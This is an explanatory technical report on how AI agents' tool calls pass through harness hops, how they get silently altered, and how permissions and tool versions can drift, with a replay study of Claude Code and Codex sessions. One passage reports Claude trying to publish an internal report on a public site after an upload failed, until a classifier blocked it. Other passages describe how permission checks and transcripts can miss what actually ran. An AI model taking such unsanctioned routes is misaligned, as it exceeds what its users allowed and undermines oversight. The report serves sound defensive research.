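# Integrity of the control channel between an AI model and its execution harness

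## How a model's request becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other programs. On its own, the model can only produce text. To read a file or run a command, it writes a request in a fixed format, and a surrounding program, the harness, reads the request and has it carried out. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the software layer that gives a model its tools, memory, permission limits and feedback. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two harnesses for programming work.

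The control channel carries a request from the model to the program that acts on it, and carries the result back. Several programs sit along this route, often written by different people, and each parses text that another one produced. They can parse the same text differently. As a result, an agent can delete the wrong file even when the model's request named the right one and a person approved deleting it. The channel has integrity when the model's request, the permission, the action and the reported outcome all match.

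### Tool calls are text

A tool call is a model's structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide defines it as a special kind of response from the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits the request, other code performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

A model's tool call is text that the model generates. According to *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026), the provider's server combines the instructions, the conversation and the list of tools into one long prompt, with special markers between the parts. The model was trained on many examples of this format, so at some point it writes the markers that the receiving software interprets as "call this tool". Unless the provider blocks every next token that would break the format (constrained decoding), the model is following a learned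 convention, which it can get slightly wrong.

### One deletion, station by station

Suppose a folder holds two files, `notes.txt` and `old notes.txt`, and a user asks an agent to delete the second.

The harness sends the model a list of tool descriptions before the model sees the request. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, prints part of the list that Codex sends. Each function tool in it has a name, a description in ordinary English and a schema for the names, types and limits of its arguments. The entry for the shell tool, which runs typed commands, declares a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model never receives the code behind a tool, so it relies on the description and any earlier results.

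The model now writes its call. In roughly the form that Codex stores, it looks like this:

```
{"type": "function_call",
 "name": "shell",
 "arguments": "{\"command\": \"rm -f \\\"old notes.txt\\\"\"}",
 "call_id": "call_1"}
```

`rm` is the standard Unix command for deleting files, and `-f` suppresses the error for files that do not exist. The filename contains a space, so it needs quotation marks. The command is text inside the arguments, and the arguments are text inside the message, so each quotation mark is preceded by several backslashes. Each program that unwraps a layer has to remove exactly the right number of backslashes.

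A parser turns the first layers of the model's text into a structure, and the harness checks the arguments against the schema. If a required argument is missing, the harness usually returns an error message that the model can read and act on. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* notes that the company's model, Claude, will retry an invalid request two or three times before apologising to the user.

Next, the policy layer, which may be a set of rules, a classifier or a person, decides whether the call may run. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) state the principle in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*: the system must still authorise what the model proposes. Claude Code checks a call against deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and the first match decides. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness enforces these rules,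 so instructions in the prompt can change what the model attempts but not what the harness permits. For a shell command, the harness checks the rules against the command text the model wrote, after some tidying. When the rules didn't settle whether a call could run, Claude Code used to ask a person. Since August 2026, an automated classifier has made that decision by default in new sessions on several of the company's plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

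The approved call then travels along the execution path, meaning every program between the model and the executor, the program that finally does the work. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, count five hops for a shell command. A hop is a step where one side writes the call out and the next side reads it:

1. The harness writes out the arguments of the tool call.
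2. A wrapper on the host machine passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands.
3. The shell parses the command into words.
4. The operating system hands those words to the program they name.
5. That program parses its own arguments.

Here the executor is `rm`. It deletes the file and, as it normally does on success, prints nothing.

The harness wraps this empty output in a result message with the call's identifier, which links the result to the request. It then adds the call and the result to the transcript, the stored sequence of messages in the session, and sends the whole sequence to the model again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model writes a message for the user instead of another call. The transcript is the model's record of its earlier actions. In long sessions this record is incomplete, because Codex replaces the history with a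 shorter version once it passes a set length.

### Tools that other people run

Many tools run outside the harness, in programs maintained by others. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for reaching them. Its July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, and Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories.

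In the Model Context Protocol, the harness sends a server the request `tools/list` and gets back tool names, descriptions and schemas, which it shows to the model. When the model writes a call, the harness sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The list of tools may change, and a server can notify clients that have asked to be told of changes. The specification distinguishes protocol errors, where the request had the wrong structure, from tool execution errors, where the tool received the request but could not complete it. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

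With MCP, more components read a call before it reaches the tool. Since the July release, calls over the web carry the tool's name in a header as well as in the message body, so that a gateway can authorise a call without opening the body. Protections can also differ depending on which tool receives the call. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which limits what a command can touch, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so MCP tools are responsible for enforcing their own limits.

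### Four accounts of one action

A single deletion can leave four records, which match in a healthy run. If one hop interprets the quotation marks as its own syntax and strips them, the command changes. Yang and colleagues document this fault as quote consumption, in which `console.log("test")` becomes `console.log(test)`. In the same way, `rm -f "old notes.txt"` becomes `rm -f old notes.txt`, which is a command to delete two files, `old` and `notes.txt`.

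| Account | Healthy run | Run with lost quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| What the model wrote | delete `old notes.txt` | delete `old notes.txt` |
| What the policy layer approved | delete `old notes.txt` | delete `old notes.txt` |
| What the executor ran | delete `old notes.txt` | delete `old` and `notes.txt` |
| What the result reported | no output, no error | no output, no error |

The user has lost the wrong file. No file named `old` exists, but `-f` suppresses the error message that would have revealed the problem. This is a changed call, because the receiver interprets it as a different action from the one the model wrote. It is also a silent failure, because no error comes back, and the model will tell the user that the job is done.

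Only the third account differs, and ordinary records lack it. Yang and colleagues point out that a transcript holds the call and the result but not what each hop received. Someone who reads this transcript afterwards will find a correct command followed by an unremarkable result. When a changed call does produce an error, the transcript can still be misleading, because the error message refers to the model's text and the model then tries to correct a command that was already correct.

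The second account also has weaknesses. A command covered by an allow rule runs without a prompt, so the approval may be a rule that someone wrote weeks earlier. Developers who build on Anthropic's agent software can also add hooks, which are custom code that can allow, refuse or modify a request. When a hook modifies a request, the approved call differs by design from the written one. A person's approval is also weak evidence that they read the command. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. In a test that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt partway through the session showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

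### How the accounts come apart

Malformed messages are the most familiar source of disagreement. Ronacher describes a case from Pi, a harness whose edit tool takes pairs of old and new text. Some newer Claude models wrote the correct pair but added a field that isn't in the schema, such as `requireUnique`. Pi rejected the call and asked for another. Claude Code, by Ronacher's reading of its code, silently drops unknown fields and runs the call. The same kind of mistake therefore causes an error in one harness and a successful edit in the other, though the edit that runs differs slightly from the one the model wrote. A well-formed message can also become malformed in transit, as the filename did above.

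In schema drift, the tool changes while the message stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 both accept a request to create a repository that gives only a name, but version 1.4 makes the repository private by default and version 1.3 makes it public. Suppose a model reads the version 1.4 description and correctly leaves out the privacy setting to create a private repository. If an operator rolls the server back to version 1.3 while the call waits for approval, the unchanged call is still valid but creates a public repository. Kim and Kang confirmed both defaults by running the unmodified releases against a recorder that stood in for GitHub. They note that an ordinary MCP call contains a name and arguments but nothing that identifies which version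 of the tool it was written for.

Drift can also widen what a tool can do. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined a file-reading tool that kept its name and description but, partway through a session, lost its sandbox restriction and gained a field for an outside web address. The paper found that the official Python kit for MCP sent a call that only the wider definition permits.

Problems arise when the harness returns an ambiguous result to the model. In Anthropic's message format, a result's content and error flag are both optional, so a message containing only the call's identifier is valid. After a deletion, an empty result normally means success, but it would look the same if the harness had failed to capture an error message from `rm`. Timeouts are worse, because when a harness stops waiting after thirty seconds, the file may be gone, still there, or about to be deleted. A model that takes the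 timeout for a failure will try again, which does little harm if the action is a deletion but much more if it is a payment. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, developers should make timeouts on the caller's side distinguishable from errors sent by the server.

### Problems of a different kind

Many agent failures happen even though the control channel works correctly. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. Claude chose a bad action, but the channel worked because the classifier judged the call that Claude had written. A badly written policy is also a separate problem. Some Claude Code users have a rule that allows every shell command, and if the agent then deletes something valuable, the policy layer approved exactly what the executor ran. Instructions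 planted in data, such as text in an email that steers the model towards something the user never wanted, corrupt the request before the model writes it, and even a perfect channel would deliver that request unchanged.

A rough test is whether the four accounts match. If they do, the fault lies in the choice, the rule or the source of the instruction. Yang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They define intent as the call the model wrote, rather than what the model or the user hoped to achieve. By that definition, a command with the wrong syntax for its shell is the model's error, though from the outside it can look identical to a command that a hop has damaged.

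### Where the transcripts go

After a session ends, people and automated monitors can read its transcript to judge what the agent did. Developers also train models on rollouts, which are recorded attempts at a task. Anthropic reports that it has optimised Claude on thousands of successful rollouts that use Claude's own tool definitions. The same transcripts can serve both purposes. When Anthropic graded flagged Claude Code sessions for harm in May and June 2026, it took them only from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A gap in the record therefore affects both oversight and training. In one set of recorded sessions, *Soei* (2026) found that 40 of 3,548 edit requests never received confirmation of success. A log written at the moment of the request would show all 40 as applied. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) guards against such errors by checking an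 agent's logs against evidence from the systems behind the tools. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) describes attempted calls that never reach the parser in a form it accepts, so the training data does not count them as calls. Conversely, Ronacher suspects that if a forgiving harness repairs a malformed call and the task succeeds, the model is rewarded and has little reason to stop making the mistake.

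## Theory: what it means for request, permission and action to agree

Anyone can see where the four accounts in the deletion example differ by comparing them. Finding such mismatches across thousands of sessions requires definitions precise enough for a program to check. Three papers from 2026 provide such definitions, one for the delivery of a call, one for its permission, and one for the time it spends waiting.

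### Delivery: every hop receives the same action

Yang and colleagues start from the action *a* that the written call denotes under the tool's contract, which is the shell syntax or argument rules in the description the model saw. For a shell command, *a* consists of the program to run, its arguments in order, any operators joining commands, the working directory, the relevant environment settings and the program's input. For a structured tool, *a* is the set of argument values.

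The execution path Π is a sequence of hops, and *r_i* is the action that the receiver at hop *i* gets when it parses what arrived. The path delivers the call intact when

```
r_i = a   for every i
```

If this fails, the first hop at which it fails is the first divergence:

```
FD(a, Π) = min { i | r_i ≠ a }
```

In the deletion example, *a* is `rm` with two arguments, `-f` and `old notes.txt`. Suppose the harness writes the call out correctly, but the wrapper at the second hop strips the quotation marks. Then *r_1* equals *a*, but *r_2* is `rm` with three arguments: `-f`, `old` and `notes.txt`. The first divergence is therefore at hop 2. The later hops also receive the wrong action, although they may be working correctly.

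Later hops may also have faults. If the second and fourth hops both strip quotation marks, nobody will notice the fault in the fourth until the second is repaired. Yang and colleagues therefore confirm a diagnosis by repairing only the suspected hop and rerunning the recorded session.

The formula compares actions because different texts can mean the same thing. In Bash, `"a\b"` and `"a\\b"` denote the same word. Yang and colleagues use the receiver's parser to decide whether two texts match. When they compared the raw text instead, they wrongly flagged 15 of 35 unchanged pairs.

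An agent often uses the result of one call as an argument in the next. If a hop changes the first call, the agent can reach a wrong answer even if every later call arrives exactly as written. A chain of calls therefore counts as delivered only if every call in it does.

### Binding: the call and its effects stay within the grant

Delivery has no bearing on permission, which is the subject of *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026). A developer who allows every command beginning with `npm run test` has approved a pattern before any particular command exists. Because of standing rules like this, a definition of permission cannot simply require the approved action to equal the executed one.

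Wang therefore separates the grant *G* from the call *c*. The grant records who gave permission, to which agent, in which session, for which tool and with what scope. The call has an agent, a session, a tool and arguments. When a harness runs a call without asking again, two things must hold:

```
D_G(c) is true           (the call falls within the grant)
E(c, σ) ⊆ Perm_G(c)      (its effects stay within what the grant permits)
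```

Here σ is the state of the machine when the call runs, including its settings and installed scripts. *E(c, σ)* is everything the call reads or changes, either directly or through programs it starts. *E* depends on σ because the same command can do different things on different machines.

Wang's example involves `git commit -m "wip"`, a command that saves selected changes to a project's history. A developer approves that exact text, but the project has a hook (a script that runs before each commit) that adds every changed file to the selection. When the agent later issues the approved command, the commit includes edits to a scratch file that the developer meant to leave out. The grant covers the call but not its effects. Nothing in the command would give a classifier for dangerous commands grounds to flag it.

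The first requirement can fail too. Suppose an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, which runs a command under the first agent's permission. The command matches the approved text, but a different agent issued it.

*Perm_G(c)* is the weak point of this definition. According to Wang, Claude Code's settings don't fully specify what a rule permits at this level of detail, so the paper stipulates an answer for each scenario. Under these stipulations, a test runner may read the test files it normally reads, but a commit may not pick up the scratch file through a hook that isn't in the approved text. A developer who installed that hook could reasonably object that it was meant to commit everything. Wang also limits a permission to the agent and session that received it, but acknowledges that an operator may have intended something broader. Choosing a different policy would change the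 number of failures counted.

Whether the person understood the grant is a separate matter. If the harness displays a misleading description of a command, the approval can be correctly bound to that command even though the person never meant to approve it.

### Time: the set of permitted programs never grows

A call may wait for minutes or hours before it runs, and Kim and Kang set a condition for that interval. When the model writes call *i*, a trusted part of the system records the exact version of the tool that the model was shown. It may also record one successor that a reviewer or an automatic check has already found suitable for this particular call. Together these form the starting set *A_i^0*. If *A_i(t)* is the set of programs still authorised at time *t*, then

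```
A_i(t2) ⊆ A_i(t1) ⊆ A_i^0   whenever t2 ≥ t1
```

Any protected effect must come from a program in the set at that moment. The set can shrink, for instance when an operator withdraws a version, but it can't grow. The recorded successor may take over only after the original version is retired.

The request for a private GitHub repository was written for version 1.4 of the server. If no successor is recorded, the set contains only version 1.4. If the operator rolls the server back to version 1.3 while the call waits, the set becomes empty. Version 1.3, which would make the repository public, cannot be added to the set. The call must stop, and the model has to write a new one based on the current description.

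Under this strict rule, a new version can serve new calls but can't carry out the older call unless the record already names it, even if it would do exactly the same thing. Kim and Kang acknowledge that the operator could instead approve any future version that meets a complete specification of the permitted effects. That would interrupt fewer calls, but someone would have to write the specification and check each version against it.

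### Each condition can fail alone

| Case | Delivery | Binding | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hop strips the quotation marks from the deletion command, and the user has allowed any deletion in that folder | fails | holds | holds |
| A hook adds a scratch file to an approved commit | holds | fails | holds |
| A server moves to an unrecorded version that treats the waiting call identically | holds | holds | fails |

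In the first case the user loses the wrong file, and no permission check would have prevented this because the permission covers both files. In the second, every hop received the right command. The third does no harm. When the Time condition is breached, an unapproved program has acted, and whether that matters depends on what the program did. A single fault can break several conditions. The GitHub rollback breaks Time, and also Binding if the approval covered only a private repository.

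*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that separate components can each be well designed and still disagree about which object a person authorised, whether an earlier approval covers a later refinement of the action, or when a decision goes stale. The paper proposes tying each decision to one fully specified action, along with the evidence and policy versions behind it, and then issuing a single-use permission. It states that this doesn't guarantee that every route to the tool passes through the check, or that the tool carries out the action faithfully. Delivery after the check therefore still needs its own test.

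None of the three formulas covers the result of the action. If a payment call times out and the model retries it, both payments can satisfy all three conditions. Kim and Kang leave preventing duplicate effects to a separate policy. The single-use permission that Wu and colleagues propose would stop a retry that reused it, but a system could still pay twice if it issued a new permission for the retry.

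### Why "intent" means the written call

All three definitions start from something on record (the text of a call, the text of a grant, or the tool version behind a description) rather than from the user's goal. Yang and colleagues chose this approach to distinguish damage on the path from a mistake by the model. If intent meant the user's goal, a wrong command from the model and a correct command damaged on the path would both count as departures from it, and the measurement wouldn't show which program to repair. Wang likewise prefers an explicit policy to a guess about what an operator had in mind, because other people can test claims made under an explicit policy.

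The choice leaves out failures that begin before the call exists. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, give the example of Alice, who asks for an economy flight from New York to Boston tomorrow morning for under $250. One agent chooses an 8:00 departure, and another picks an economy ticket listed at $235. A booking service then adds $28 in taxes and seat fees, bringing the price Alice pays to $263. It checks only that a seat is available and that the payment completes. Every call could arrive exactly as written, on the right version of every tool. Binding would fail only if the booking service's grant included the $250 limit.

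The authorization-execution gap is the difference between what a person intends to authorise and what the agent does. The paper traces it to three sources: incomplete instructions, outside content that the agent treats as if the user had written it, and limits that get lost when one agent hands work to another. It calls the second source "channel-level corruption", meaning content such as an advert for a seat upgrade, not damaged messages. The paper also assumes the system that checks permissions is trustworthy, so it leaves out many of the faults that the three conditions describe.

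One objection is that the gap is only a new name for known failures. The paper concedes that it has found no new kind of failure but defends the concept as an aid to diagnosis. If an agent leaks private information, for example, the cause could be a vague instruction, planted text or a limit lost in a handoff, and each needs a different remedy. This defence is fair, but the paper argues from examples and doesn't test whether its categories help people find causes more reliably.

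A system can also be dangerous before any call goes wrong. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off command-by-command approval on machines that could reach a production database. Two of their agents deleted tables there. The tables were temporary, the developers wanted them gone, and no production data was lost, but nothing in the setup would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one. A test that examines calls one at a time would pass both deletions and miss this exposure, so the paper proposes keeping a record of the exposure until someone removes it or accepts the risk.

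### The broader proposal: intent-to-execution integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, want a definition that runs all the way from the user's words to the effects on the machine. They compare an agent to a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes, and researchers have proved this for CompCert, a realistic compiler for the C language. An agent should preserve the meaning of a request in the same way. The proposal breaks this down into four properties:

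- **Instruction integrity:** every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- **Data flow integrity:** sensitive data reaches only authorised destinations.
- **Judgment integrity:** irrelevant material planted in a document does not change the agent's decision about it.
- **Tool integrity:** each component does only what its interface and documentation declare.

Judgment integrity requires that *J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)*, where *J(q, d)* is the agent's decision on request *q* after reading data *d*, and δ is an insertion that shouldn't affect the correct answer. For example, an agent reviewing a paper should give it the same score with or without a sentence praising the paper.

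Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are sufficient together. They say that at each step an agent is reasoning, constructing an action or executing one, and they match each way an adversary could corrupt these operations with a property that prevents it. The argument is reasonable within those terms, but it covers only corruption by an adversary, and the GitHub rollback involves no adversary. The user asked for the repository, no secret data moved, nobody influenced the agent's judgment, and version 1.3 did what its documentation declares. All four properties can hold while a repository that should be private becomes public. Intent-to-execution integrity therefore doesn't replace the three narrower conditions, though it covers much that they omit.

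The compiler analogy is also limited, because the proof for CompCert depended on C programs having a meaning that can be defined mathematically. Alice's request is too ambiguous for that, since "under $250" could refer to the listed fare or the final charge. A tool call is much closer to source code in this respect, which is a reason to start measuring there.

Qu and colleagues present their standard as an ideal for comparing defences, in response to the possible objection that it is too strong for practical systems. They liken it to software verification, which defines correctness even for programs too large to verify today. None of the 11 defences they assess fully provides all four properties. One of these, CaMeL, derives an agent's sequence of tool calls from the trusted request alone. They credit it with full instruction and data flow integrity, but with neither of the other two properties.

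### Older versions of the same problems

People working in computer security encountered the problems behind all three conditions long before AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The company had let its compiler write to a system folder so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

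The compiler had two sets of permissions, its own and the user's, and could not specify which one applied to a particular write. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but soon found that some programs needed more than two sets. Hardy argued instead for capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A shell command from an agent separates the reference from the permission again. It names a file in text, while the permission to delete that file typically comes from the user's account and covers many other files, so the permission still works if a hop changes the name. If the executor had held a capability for `old notes.txt` alone, losing the quotation marks could not have caused it to delete `notes.txt`.

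Binding also depends on complete mediation, a principle Saltzer and Schroeder stated in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may since have changed. A standing allow rule is one such remembered check. In the commit hook example, complete mediation would require checking each file the hook adds as well as the command.

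Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended refusing access by default, which makes silent failures less likely. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let something through and may go unnoticed in normal use. They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

The Time condition comes from work on the gap between check and use. In 1996, Bishop and Dilger's *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* defined the flaw as a program checking a property of an object and then acting as if the property still holds when it no longer does. The paper pays particular attention to names. A Unix system looks up a file's path again each time a program uses it, so the same path can lead to a different file a moment later, whereas a file descriptor, the reference a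 program gets when it opens a file, stays attached to that file. A tool's name in the Model Context Protocol behaves like a path, because the harness sends the name and whichever server version is running handles the call.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies the idea to language-model agents. Its benchmark has 66 tasks in which a file or a response could change after the agent had checked it. Three countermeasures together reduced the share of executed runs containing such a flaw from 12% to 8%. Kim and Kang study a different case, in which the object and the call stay the same but the program interpreting the call changes.

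Delivery descends from language-theoretic security, which treats a program's inputs as a formal language. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011; journal version 2013), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that components must interpret the messages they exchange identically. If a sender encodes message *M* with *E* and a receiver decodes it with *D*, problems arise whenever *D(E(M)) ≠ M*. Different implementations of one standard are often "mutually intelligible dialects", whose differences stay hidden in ordinary exchanges. The extra field that Pi rejects and Claude Code drops is a small example.

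Sassaman and colleagues also drew on the result that no algorithm can always determine whether two sufficiently complex grammars describe the same language. A message format is complex enough for this limit to apply if one field determines the structure of another, as a length field does. In general, then, nobody can certify in advance that two parsers for such a format will agree on every message. Sassaman and colleagues advise designers to keep formats simple enough for an algorithm to settle the question. Checking a single call is much easier, because an investigator can run each receiver's parser on that call and compare the results, as Yang and colleagues do.

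### Frequency

None of these definitions gives a rate, because in Bishop and Dilger's analysis a flaw needs both a gap in the program and surroundings in which something can change during that gap. An analyst can find the gap by reading code, but the surroundings vary from one machine to another. For agents, they depend on which wrappers people run, which hooks their projects contain and how often operators roll servers back. Wang planted the hook in the commit scenario and doesn't claim that the measured rates predict how often such failures happen elsewhere. Salomon and colleagues likewise don't treat their three developers as an estimate of how common the exposure is. Estimating how often calls change in ordinary use requires records of ordinary sessions.

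## Replays of recorded sessions: how often a tool call changes on its way

Yang and colleagues collected such records from six developers at one company, who used Claude Code and Codex on Windows for their normal work over 11 weeks. The sessions contain 47,828 shell calls. When Yang and colleagues replayed the calls along their execution paths, about 2.5% arrived as a different action from the one the model had written. Among calls with features that can trigger the fault, the share was 10.0%.

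### Observing a call without running it

Transcripts don't record what each hop received, and rerunning an old call isn't a safe way to find out. The second run might delete another file or send a message twice, and the machine has changed since the first run.

The study instead replaces the program that would have carried out the command with a small one called a witness. The harness starts the witness in the usual way, so the command passes through the same wrapper as before. The witness records the text it receives without executing it.

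The witness is installed differently at each hop. Bash, the standard shell on most Linux systems, has a setting called `BASH_ENV` that names a file to run before the command. Yang and colleagues point it at the witness, which records the command and exits before Bash runs it. For PowerShell, a Windows shell, the witness determines which script PowerShell would have run and parses it without running it. To observe the arguments PowerShell passes to another program, the researchers replace that program with a dummy that lists the arguments it received. For tools with structured arguments, the witness records the values that reach the tool's code.

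Since different texts can represent the same action, the study runs the sent and received versions of each call through the parser of the program that received it. For Bash, it compares the words, the operators that join commands and the contents of any heredoc (a block of text inside a command, which agents often use to write files). It compares parse trees for PowerShell and argument lists for other programs. This method could determine whether the two versions were equivalent for 99.98% of the 32,259 Bash calls in the sessions.

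Several checks suggest that the verdicts are reliable. Two people who did not know the verdicts labelled 120 pairs of sent and received texts by whether both texts would have the same effect. The parser comparison matched their labels on all 115 pairs where they agreed. A language model that read the same texts did no better than plain text comparison. Yang and colleagues also altered 297 commands, and the parser comparison caught all 262 that Bash ran differently from the originals. They then planted faults at known hops in 168 test deliveries. The method identified the right hop in all 30 deliveries where the program received something different, and it raised no false alarms in the other 138.

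### Four ways a call changes

| Mechanism | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Quote consumption | `{"key": "value"}` | `{key: value}` |
| Re-expansion | `about %PATH%` | `about C:\Windows;C:\Tools` |
| Truncation | `echo one`, then `echo two` on a new line | `echo one` |
| Arity change | three arguments: `red`, an empty one, `blue` | two arguments: `red`, `blue` |

Quote consumption, which damaged the deletion command for `old notes.txt`, happens when a second program parses the text. The example in the table comes from the documentation for Azure's command-line tool, where *quoting-issues-with-powershell.md* warns that PowerShell drops double quotes inside an argument when it starts another program. The warning is for people who type commands themselves, so the fault isn't specific to agents.

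Re-expansion occurs when a program interprets literal text from the model as special syntax. Windows batch files replace `%PATH%` with the list of folders where Windows looks for programs, so a note about `%PATH%` arrives with that list in its place. Bash similarly treats an exclamation mark followed by a letter in typed input as a reference to an earlier command.

Truncation cuts a call short. `cmd.exe`, an older Windows shell, ends a command at its first line break. Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, cuts off a quoted argument after 8,186 characters (strictly, UTF-16 code units). The same layer of Git Bash also merges each pair of backslashes into one, which Yang and colleagues count as truncation too. Merged backslashes are easy to overlook. For example, the Python string `"C:\\new"` becomes `"C:\new"`, in which Python reads `\n` as a line break.

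An arity change alters the number of arguments. A hop may drop an empty argument, as in the table, or split an argument at a space.

### Rates in ordinary work on Windows

Most shell commands are short and plain, with nothing that a hop could parse incorrectly. Yang and colleagues therefore concentrate on "exposed" calls. A Bash call counts as exposed if it contains a heredoc, a pair of backslashes, or at least 1,000 characters. A PowerShell call counts if it starts another program with a fixed argument that is empty or contains a double quote, a backslash or white space. They selected these calls by their text alone, before looking at what happened to them. In the replay, no Bash call outside the exposed set changed.

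| Route | Exposed calls | Changed calls | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's Bash tool | 7,491 | 902 | 12.0% |
| Claude Code through PowerShell | 2,407 | 125 | 5.2% |
| Codex through PowerShell | 2,084 | 172 | 8.3% |
| All | 11,982 | 1,199 | 10.0% |

The study's headline figure for Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0%, is the share of exposed calls that changed. Of all the Bash calls in the sessions, about 2.8% changed. The risk depends heavily on a command's content and length. Among exposed Bash calls, 67.0% of those with a pair of backslashes changed, as did every call of at least 8,000 characters. A long session is likely to contain at least one changed call, as 23 of the 27 sessions with 100 or more Bash calls did.

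Of the 902 changed Bash calls, 663 ran with merged backslashes. The researchers' repair, active for the last three weeks, delivered another 227 correctly, one call stopped at the approval prompt, and Git Bash cut 11 short, all of which failed with an error. Of the 663, 535 (80.7%) were silent, meaning that the result contained no error flag and no message about parsing or quoting. An attentive reader or the model might still have noticed odd output in some of them. Since the permission rules apply to the written command, the action that ran in these 535 cases was not the one the policy layer had checked. The study counts wrong actions, including trivial ones, and doesn't measure harm.

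On the PowerShell routes, the change happens later, when PowerShell passes arguments to another program. Of the 297 calls changed there, 196 lost a double quote inside a value and 127 delivered a different number of arguments, and some did both.

The exposed Bash calls come from only 39 sessions, and calls in one session share a machine, a wrapper and usually a task. The six developers are colleagues and may also have similar habits. Two developers from outside the company contributed further Windows sessions, in which the same kinds of change appeared much less often, in 5 of 605 exposed calls and 2 of 52. All seven changes were silent. The study is therefore good evidence that the fault occurs in ordinary Windows use, but the rate for another group of developers could be far from 10.0%.

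### Linux and harnesses that type

On Linux, a harness usually passes a command to Bash as a single argument. Yang and colleagues found that commands sent this way arrived exactly as written in all 1,779 calls through four harnesses, 4,012 calls by nine developers, and 161,214 Codex calls that outside developers contributed. The 10.0% figure therefore doesn't apply to a developer who runs Codex or Claude Code on Linux.

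On Linux, commands changed only where the harness did something else with them before Bash parsed them. Terminus-2, a harness that competes on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark of command-line tasks, types commands into an interactive Bash window as a person would. A tab character in the command then triggers Bash's autocompletion, and an exclamation mark inside double quotes can recall an earlier command. The researchers typed Python programs from Toolathlon, another agent benchmark, into Bash in this way. Of the 1,118 programs with an exclamation mark inside double quotes, 1,113 changed, compared with 2 of the 12,030 programs with neither a tab nor such an exclamation mark.

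These conditions are uncommon in real runs. Among 4,356 scored leaderboard runs of Terminus-2 and a related harness, 137 (about 3%) contained a batch of keystrokes that changed in transit. Yang and colleagues searched 203,710 public transcripts for `event not found`, the message Bash prints when it fails to recall an earlier command. The message appeared in 1,532 of the 113,674 transcripts from harnesses that type commands, and in none of the 90,036 from harnesses that don't.

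Other harnesses rewrite the command. SWE-ReX splits it into pieces and rejoins them with semicolons, and OpenHands adds escape characters. Aider asks the model for Bash commands but runs them in the system's default shell, which on some Linux machines is dash, a smaller shell that lacks some of Bash's features. Dash changed 72 test commands, 45 of them silently. The study attributes these changes to the path because the prompt asks for Bash and the model wrote Bash.

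All ten harnesses in the study changed at least one call on one platform or the other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the cause is how a harness starts a shell or a program, rather than the operating system or the model. The Linux results support this well, since the same shell received a command intact from one harness and altered from another.

### Tools other than the shell

There is less evidence about tool calls outside the shell. Yang and colleagues sent 20 values containing quotes, backslashes, line breaks and other special characters to 22 MCP servers, and ten servers changed at least one value. A server for fetching web pages turned a backslash in an address into a forward slash. On Windows, a file server that received the name `a:b` wrote the data into a hidden stream attached to a file called `a`. Both servers reported success, and neither tool's description mentioned the behaviour.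 Because the researchers chose these values to provoke faults, the result doesn't show how often ordinary MCP calls change.

Agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard have similar problems. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast such agents work, compared the models' responses with the actions their harnesses carried out. A Gemini harness received a call to scroll down by five clicks of the mouse wheel and scrolled up by 600 instead. The scrolling test failed in all six repetitions before the benchmark's developers corrected the harness, and passed in all six afterwards. A harness for the model Qwen3.5 released the Ctrl key before clicking and silently discarded every tool call after the first in a response. Like Yang and colleagues, *cua-speedrun* attributed a mistake to the model if the model wrote the wrong call, as when one described a triple-click but wrote a double-click.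 The benchmark gives examples but no rate. The examples show that calls can change even when no shell or quotation marks are involved.

### Who gets the blame for an error

Some changed calls do return an error, but its wording doesn't reveal whether the model or the path was at fault. Of the 47,828 calls, 426 came back with a Bash or Python parse error. Yang and colleagues traced each one as follows:

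1. The interpreter parses the model's text with execution switched off. If the text doesn't parse, the model made the mistake.
2. If the text parses, the witness receives it along the original path. If it arrives changed, the path is at fault.
3. If it arrives intact and starts another interpreter, the error arose inside that second interpreter.

An error at a line number beyond the end of the model's text is also evidence that the path changed the call, because the wrapper must have added that line.

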